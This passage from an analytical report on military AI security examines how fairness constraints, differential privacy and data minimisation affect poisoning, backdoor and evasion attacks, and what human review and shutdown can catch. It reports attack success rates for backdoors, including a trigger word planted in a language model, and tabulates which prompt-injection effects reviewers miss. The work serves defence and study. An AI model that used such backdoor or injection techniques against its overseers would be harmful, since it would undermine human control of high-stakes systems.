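The fairness limit lowered the model's accuracy by three points under attack and by about three points on unaltered records. The share of correct answers that the attack could flip hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.0%, so in this case the limit did not make the model easier to mislead.

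Rivas and Frank used a different kind of fairness, which would suit a targeting system badly because it would require the detector to label the same share of vehicles as military in a quiet province as at the front. It also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Without the fairness limit, the share of high earners the robust network correctly identified was 9.9 percentage points higher for men than for women, and with the limit it was 9.8 points higher for women.

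*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) states that fairness measures can make under-represented groups easier to attack, and that robust training can widen the differences in accuracy between classes. It relies on Tran and colleagues for part of this, so it isn't independent confirmation. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, robust training barely changed the gap on unaltered records and prevented most of the widening that the attack would otherwise have caused.

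### Planted examples that look like a minority

The evidence on poisoning is more worrying. Developers often don't know which group each training example belongs to, so some methods rely on guesses. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. This is meant to help rare groups, where the first model is expected to make most of its errors, but it also gives extra weight to newly planted poison, which the first model gets wrong because it is rare and contradicts the rest of the data.

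Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested this on CelebA, about 163,000 celebrity photographs that a model sorts into blond and not blond. Blond men are the neglected group. When the researchers poisoned 1% of the data with a backdoor, the method picked out 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned pictures. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they stopped the method from boosting the poison. On Waterbirds, a much smaller set of bird pictures, boosting the poison raised the success rate from 0.5% to 20.4%.

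Defences against poisoning have the opposite fault. One, EPIc, deletes training examples that look isolated, and it deleted most of the rarest group along with the poison. On a tenth of the CelebA dataset, accuracy for the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers protected minority pictures from deletion. Combining the two methods didn't solve the problem.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites a finding by Chang and colleagues that models trained under fairness constraints lost much more accuracy to poisoning than models trained without them. But the survey also reports that group fairness can make it harder to infer a person's sensitive attributes from a model's answers. *Fairis* (2026) warns of a risk in collaborative training, in which several parties build one model without pooling their data. If the rule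 for combining their contributions favours fairness, a dishonest member can exploit it. Allied armies that train a shared detector would have to consider this risk.

### The case for broader data

The best security argument for fairness is that an enemy will look for the group on which a model does worst. If a detector finds 97% of launchers in Europe but only 70% in the desert, adding desert pictures to its training data could close the gap.

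Adding a penalty redistributes errors using the information the model already has, whereas collecting new pictures may teach it to tell the two kinds of truck apart, so that fewer of them lie near the boundary. Tran and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about fairness achieved through better data. But none of these studies attacks two equally fair models, one trained with a penalty and the other with more data, to compare their resistance.

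There is little direct evidence that more data helps against evasion. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, a software library for testing how defences affect other risks, note that larger data sets typically give more robust models, and suspect this is why their classifiers kept 9–10% accuracy under attack on CelebA but only 3.8% on the smaller CIFAR-10. But the CelebA task had only two possible answers, compared with ten for CIFAR-10, which could explain the difference just as well.

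More data won't always equalise errors either. Sanderson and colleagues point out that accuracy can differ between groups even when each has the same number of examples. In that case, a force could ban the detector in regions where it performs poorly, but an enemy who learned of the ban would know where to put launchers.

### A privacy guarantee that also limits poisoning

Boosting rare examples helps a poisoner, so one would expect muting them to hinder him, and differential privacy does roughly that. Let M(D) be the model that a randomised training method M produces from data D. The method is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

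$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]$$

In differential privacy, a small ε means that the model reveals little about whether a particular record was in the training data. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used the same property to limit poisoning, since it also limits how much one poisoned record can affect the model. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any training result by up to exp(ε), so an attacker who changes k records can multiply it by up to exp(kε).

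Suppose that training on clean data has a 2% chance of producing a model that misses a certain launcher, and that ε is 0.1. An attacker who adds 10 records can raise this to at most

$$0.02\times e^{10\times0.1}\approx5.4\%$$

With 40 records, the limit exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. With 250, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested, the factor is about 72 billion. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee any protection against an attack of that size, though the attack may still fail.

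Many practical systems use a weaker version of the differential privacy guarantee, which allows a small extra probability δ. During training, they limit each example's gradient to a maximum length, which is called clipping, and then add random noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that this can weaken poisoning because poisoned examples tend to produce unusually large gradients that point in unusual directions. Clipping removes their advantage in size, and the noise partly masks their direction.

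Waheed and colleagues tested this on a language model with three billion parameters, which they trained on 67,349 short texts to recognise positive and negative opinions. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf".

| Poisoned records | Attack success, ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
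| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The protection at 67 records is far better than the theory guarantees, because even at ε = 1 the bound is useless after a handful of records. Clipping may provide most of this protection. Waheed and colleagues cite one analysis that attributes the protection to clipping alone, and another in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones. They also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that seem out of place, which held attack success to about 8% at every level of poisoning. However, such a filter can easily spot a nonsense word but might miss an ordinary phrase.

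*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the theory to attackers who change both the training data and the later input, as a backdoor requires. Its method can certify that a particular answer will not change as long as both changes stay within stated limits. According to *Truth Serum* (2022), attackers can poison training data to make a model leak other people's records, but differential privacy helps against this because its guarantee holds for any data set, including a poisoned one.

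In Waheed and colleagues' test, private training lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. These figures are averages, and Sanderson and colleagues report that the loss is usually minor overall but can be considerably greater for under-represented groups. If an army has only three photographs of a new launcher, private training limits their influence on the model just as it would limit the influence of three poisoned ones.

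### Robust training can expose the training data

Hardening a model against evasion can make it easier for an attacker to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) describes a robust model that was right on 96% of attacked training examples but only 47% of attacked test examples. Robust training makes the model's predictions less sensitive to small changes in its training examples, but *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) explains that this stability doesn't fully carry over to new inputs.

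An attacker could alter a picture slightly and guess "member" if the model still classifies it correctly. The membership advantage would be 0.96 − 0.47 = 0.49. Because this simple test would wrongly flag 47% of outsiders, it would be more useful for checking one suspected document than for picking informers out of a long list.

Robust training doesn't worsen every privacy attack. Waheed and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on attempts to infer a person's race or sex. They also found that copies of robust models often matched the originals more closely, which may make extraction easier, but some of those models were so inaccurate that a thief would have gained little.

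### What nobody collected

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data a task needs. It is the simplest protection, because no attack can extract a record that was never in the training data. A vehicle detector needs pictures of vehicles but probably not the faces of drivers or the exact coordinates of the drone. Leaving these details out protects them against future attacks as well as known ones. Deleting only the names is weaker, because outsiders may be able to identify people by combining the remaining data with other sources, as Sanderson and colleagues warn.

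Collecting or keeping less data can also make a model less accurate and conflict with other norms. An agency that deletes its training pictures can't retrain the model to find out whether poison caused a fatal error. If it never records which group a person belongs to, it can't measure the model's errors by group, and it may turn to methods that guess the groups, the kind that made the poison more effective on CelebA. For a detector, recording the region where each picture was taken would avoid this with little loss of privacy.

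### Birds, faces and income records

None of these experiments used military data, although DARPA's GARD programme and the intelligence research agency IARPA partly funded Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues. The face photographs come closest to a defence use, but UTKFace pictures are only 48 pixels wide, and picking out blond celebrities is a different task from identifying people at a checkpoint. The Waterbirds results may also be relevant, because models trained on that dataset fail on water birds photographed on land, much as a detector may fail on a familiar truck in unfamiliar terrain. The remaining results come from census records, short opinion texts and standard sets of small pictures.

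The poisoning bound is a theorem about the training method, so it applies to military data too. The rule that uncollected data can't leak also applies. The conflict between fairness and robustness could be much larger or smaller on drone footage. TNO's MilCivVeh pictures of cars, trucks and tanks would allow a first test if somebody sorted them by terrain, although some groups would be very small.

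## Human judgement and the power to switch a system off as protection

Unlike fairness and privacy requirements, which take effect before a model enters service, human judgement and governability matter while people are using it, so they could limit the harm from an attack that nobody prevented during training. The case for human judgement seems almost obvious at first, because researchers have made a model turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle, a mistake no soldier would make.

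### Danks's argument

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that enemies will attack military AI but argues that human judgement can help protect it. The alterations that mislead a model, such as calculated noise or tape on a stop sign, rarely mislead people, so a person working with the system can notice that something is wrong and correct it. Danks recommends keeping humans "in (or on) the loop". A human in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system and can intervene.

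The argument depends on four premises:

- The human sees the raw evidence, not just the model's conclusion.
- The human has time to examine it.
- The same alteration doesn't mislead the human.
- The human is willing to overrule the machine.

Danks himself doubts the first two for intelligence gathering and surveillance. The world's sensors produce far more data than people can review. Some sensors run software that passes on only unusual readings and may not keep the original image. Even if analysts receive the evidence, they may not have time to look at it. His extreme example is nuclear war, where AI may shape leaders' picture of what the enemy is doing even if no AI ever decides to launch a weapon.

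### Checking 500 detections out of 10,000

Suppose a surveillance system reports 10,000 detections a day and an analyst checks a random 5% of them. If an opponent has manipulated 20 of the 10,000, the analyst will meet one on average:

$$20 \times 0.05 = 1$$

If 20 of 10,000 detections have been manipulated and an analyst checks 500 at random, the chance of seeing at least one manipulated detection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the analyst overrules the model in only half of the manipulated cases they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 40%. Checking 500 detections in an eight-hour shift leaves 58 seconds for each. To have a 95% chance of seeing a manipulated one, the analyst would need to check about 1,390 at 21 seconds each, and so would have to look at each less carefully.

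Random checking is a poor use of that time. If only 100 of the 10,000 detections lead to a proposed strike, the analyst can check all 100 and spend almost five minutes on each. An opponent who tricks the system into proposing a false target would then always have to fool the analyst too. The other 9,900 detections would go unchecked.

Checking the detector's reports doesn't help if the attack hides objects. If the detector misses 20 launchers, the analyst could check all 10,000 reports without finding one of them. The analyst would have to look at pictures in which the detector found nothing. If there are a million such pictures a day and 20 of them show a hidden launcher, checking 500 at random each day would find one about every hundred days.

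### Whether the same picture misleads people

The premise that people aren't misled is partly true by definition, because the analyst test counts a trick that also fools a competent human as ordinary deception. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reject that kind of definition for their own purposes because it would rule out adversarial examples for humans, and they wanted to test by experiment whether such examples exist.

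The researchers gave ten image classifiers an extra layer that imitates the blur of the human eye, then computed alterations that misled all ten at once. No brightness value changed by more than 32 steps on the 256-step scale, which is noticeable on a screen but generally not enough to change what an unhurried person takes the picture to show. Thirty-eight people then looked at pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by random patterns that cut short their visual impression. They had to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, the researchers turned some of the alterations upside down before adding them to the pictures, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its connection to the image.

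| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with upside-down alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the alterations had no effect, roughly half of the people in each group should do worse. In another test, neither button was correct. The picture might show an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that a model would classify it as a dog. People chose the intended wrong answer more than half the time, but the bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

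*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that subtle alterations to images can influence people too. Other studies disagree about how much human and machine perception have in common. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label many kinds of deceptive image, and might therefore help to defend against them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to the choice of images and answer options. In its five experiments, agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for such factors.

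The sceptical result supports Danks's argument better, because a reviewer who doesn't see a resemblance between the image and the machine's label is more likely to notice when the label is wrong. The brief-viewing experiment is weak evidence against review of still pictures, since even 21 seconds is about 300 times as long as the participants had. The experiment may be more relevant to an operator who watches live drone video or scrolls quickly through hundreds of images.

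A harder problem for the premise is evidence that fits both answers, like the clear and unaltered picture of the farmer's pickup.

### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on it less. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a survey experiment with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

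Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

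People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates the influence of advice that contradicted them. There were only two possible answers, so if half of the advice was wrong, it contradicted the participant half the time, whatever their own accuracy. If nobody switched after advice that agreed with them, they gave in to contradiction in

$$\frac{0.23}{0.5} = 46\%$$

of cases. The true figure is lower if some people switched for other reasons.

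With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the chance of switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as well tested raised it by less than two.

These rates don't measure automation bias directly, because they combine cases where the advice was good with cases where it was bad. Participants averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five when practising, hardly better than guessing, so following a well-tested adviser was often sensible. Some of those who did badly when practising later switched their answers on an algorithm's advice. Among those with the least AI background, only about half of these switches were corrections, and the rest were new mistakes. Among those with the most, nearly 70% were corrections.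 This suggests that training could help reviewers tell good advice from bad, although people who already know about AI may differ in other ways.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a fair substitute for the junior staff who identify aircraft. But a trained analyst would know the aircraft much better, and participants who did well during practice switched less often. On the other hand, no participant had a commander waiting for an answer. The experiment also had no attacker. An opponent would save false labels for cases in which the reviewer is unsure, so advice that is usually right could do the most damage in those cases.

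### A thousand targets in a day

The US and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best public evidence on how much time reviewers have. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed, but that the humans behind it may be unable to keep up. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

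The coalition against Islamic State took six months to carry out its first 2,000 or so strikes in Iraq and Syria, as the researcher Jessica Dorsey points out in a report by the Greek news site Newsbeast. The United States reached that number in Iran in four days, about 45 times as fast. This ratio overstates the change in review time, because planners had presumably prepared many of the Iranian targets before the war.

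The pace of strikes also reveals little without the number of reviewers. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* ("Anthropic's AI directed the strikes on over 6,000 targets"), a Bulgarian summary of US press reports, gives the same staffing figure as CSET, about 20 people in place of 2,000. If 20 people were on duty around the clock, the first day's 1,000 targets would allow

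$$\frac{20 \times 24 \times 60}{1{,}000} \approx 29 \text{ minutes}$$

of one person's time for each. That is enough for a careful look at a picture. If they had to examine ten candidates for every target they chose, it would be less than three minutes. Newsbeast also reports a goal set by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, of 1,000 good decisions an hour to select or reject targets. With 20 people, that is 72 seconds each. It was an ambition rather than a measurement, and the Pentagon has not published how long its reviewers took.

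One strike shows that review can fail even when contrary evidence is easy to obtain. An American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 165 people, mostly girls, according to Money.bg's account of a preliminary Pentagon investigation. The cause appears to have been outdated coordinates. Public satellite pictures show that the building was separated from the neighbouring military site around 2017 and had bright murals on its walls. Nobody has suggested that an opponent manipulated the data, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. But if reviewers missed an old error that a recent picture could have exposed, they could also miss data that an opponent had falsified.

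Review worked in the case of the Chinese ship, where officials stopped the operation after rechecking a single report. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need enough time to do so, and a campaign judged by its number of targets gives them little reason to take it.

### What review can and can't catch

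A reviewer sees a system's outputs, so an attack has to leave something odd in an output for them to notice.

| Attack | What reaches the reviewer | Can review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion that causes a wrong label | A label that contradicts the picture | Yes, with a clear picture and enough time |
| Evasion that hides an object | Nothing | Only by checking pictures without detections |
| Poisoning or a backdoor that causes a wrong label | A label, sometimes with a picture that fits it | Sometimes, but rarely the cause |
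| Extraction and inference | Correct answers | No |
| Prompt injection that adds a false claim | A fluent summary | Yes, by comparing it with the documents |
| Prompt injection that omits a report | A fluent summary | Only by reading all the documents |
| Prompt injection that triggers an action | A request for approval | Yes, if the request shows the whole action |

Human review may achieve little against poisoning, even when the reviewer catches an error. The reviewer corrects one label, but the model keeps making the same mistake unless somebody reports it and engineers look for the cause. An explanation from the model may help the reviewer, although attackers can manipulate that too.

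Human review therefore protects best against false targets, which are probably the errors most likely to kill civilians. An opponent who mainly wants to preserve his launchers will prefer to hide them, and review gives almost no protection against that. If review makes false targets less rewarding, it may also push opponents towards hiding, so reviewers should spend some of their time on pictures and documents that the model classified as unimportant.

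### Rules on human judgement

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, describes as core Pentagon policy since January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a human to approve every shot. Its coverage is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Software like Maven, which only proposes targets, may fall outside the directive even though it influences thousands of strikes.

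The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Gallego had warned Hegseth against speeding up deployment, shortening tests or limiting human judgement.

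The department's targeting doctrine, in a version approved in April without a public announcement, says that a human currently initiates each action and expects a shift to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It adds that fully autonomous systems may become necessary. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* notes that the same doctrine tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

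The shift from initiating to monitoring matters for security because it changes what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose an opponent has manipulated some of the proposed targets, and the person responsible is so busy that one in ten proposals goes unreviewed. A system that needs approval won't carry out the unreviewed strikes, but one that acts unless the person objects will hit every manipulated target among them. An opponent facing the second kind of system would do best to attack during a busy period.

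### Limiting the loss after an attack

Governability doesn't prevent an attack from succeeding, but it can stop the damage from continuing. If an attack does harm at a steady rate c, the total loss is roughly

$$c\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose a manipulated planning system sends three supply convoys an hour to the wrong place. If staff need ten hours to notice and another hour to stop the system, 33 convoys are misdirected. Halving the time to notice would prevent 15 of those errors, while halving the time to stop the system would prevent only one or two. Better monitoring would therefore help more in this example than a faster off switch.

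Staff can monitor a system by comparing its outputs with another source, such as reports from the convoys, or by watching for sudden changes in how often it reports each kind of vehicle. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is tiny and some projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage real-time monitoring. The office that helps staff follow those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

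Once staff notice a problem, they need a fallback, such as restricting the system to low-risk tasks, using a different sensor, restoring an earlier version of the model or doing the work by hand. The European Leadership Network recommends being able to return to manual control when anomalies arise. Restoring an earlier version of a poisoned model helps only if that version predates the poisoning. Switching the system off can't undo a strike caused by a backdoor or recover data that an attacker has already extracted. If an attack hides objects from the system, being able to switch it off does little until someone notices.

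### Provoking a shutdown

Switching a system off when it behaves strangely gives an opponent another way to attack it. The opponent may not need to make a detector miss his launchers if he can make its owner distrust it, for instance by causing a few bizarre errors or flooding it with decoys. In NIST's terms, this is an availability attack. No opponent is publicly known to have done this to a military AI system.

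Suppose a detector normally finds 90% of launchers, but only 20% under a real attack, while the staff find 50% without it. Let p be the chance that an alarm reflects a real attack rather than a staged one. Switching to manual work then finds more launchers if

$$p\,(0.50 - 0.20) > (1-p)\,(0.90 - 0.50)$$

which requires p to be above 57%. If the staff could find 80% by hand, switching would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded 14%. The opponent would also gain much less from a staged alarm, because detection would fall only from 90% to 80%. The quality of the fallback largely determines whether the off switch is a protection or a weakness.

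The same problem affects proposals to make a pause compulsory. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would stop a manipulated system even before anyone knew the cause. But an opponent who cared little for civilians could try to make the system strike them to trigger the pause. Pausing only the affected function, or only one region, during the audit would give the opponent less to gain.

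Who controls the switch also matters. The June memorandum calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This makes it harder for a supplier, or an intruder who has taken over a supplier's access, to shut down a system during a war. But a supplier may be the first to discover a backdoor affecting several customers, and would then have to wait for permission to turn the model off. Agreeing in advance on who can give that permission at night would remove much of the delay. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum also calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", but users can control a system in practice only if they can manage without it.

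Switching the software off is doubtful protection for a force that has replaced 2,000 people with 20. The force can do it in seconds, but the remaining staff can't search the same imagery by hand, and skills decline without practice. One remedy is to have some analysts search a sample of raw imagery every week without seeing the model's results. This would keep them in practice and give the force a chance to discover what an opponent has been hiding, because they would be looking at pictures the model had dismissed.
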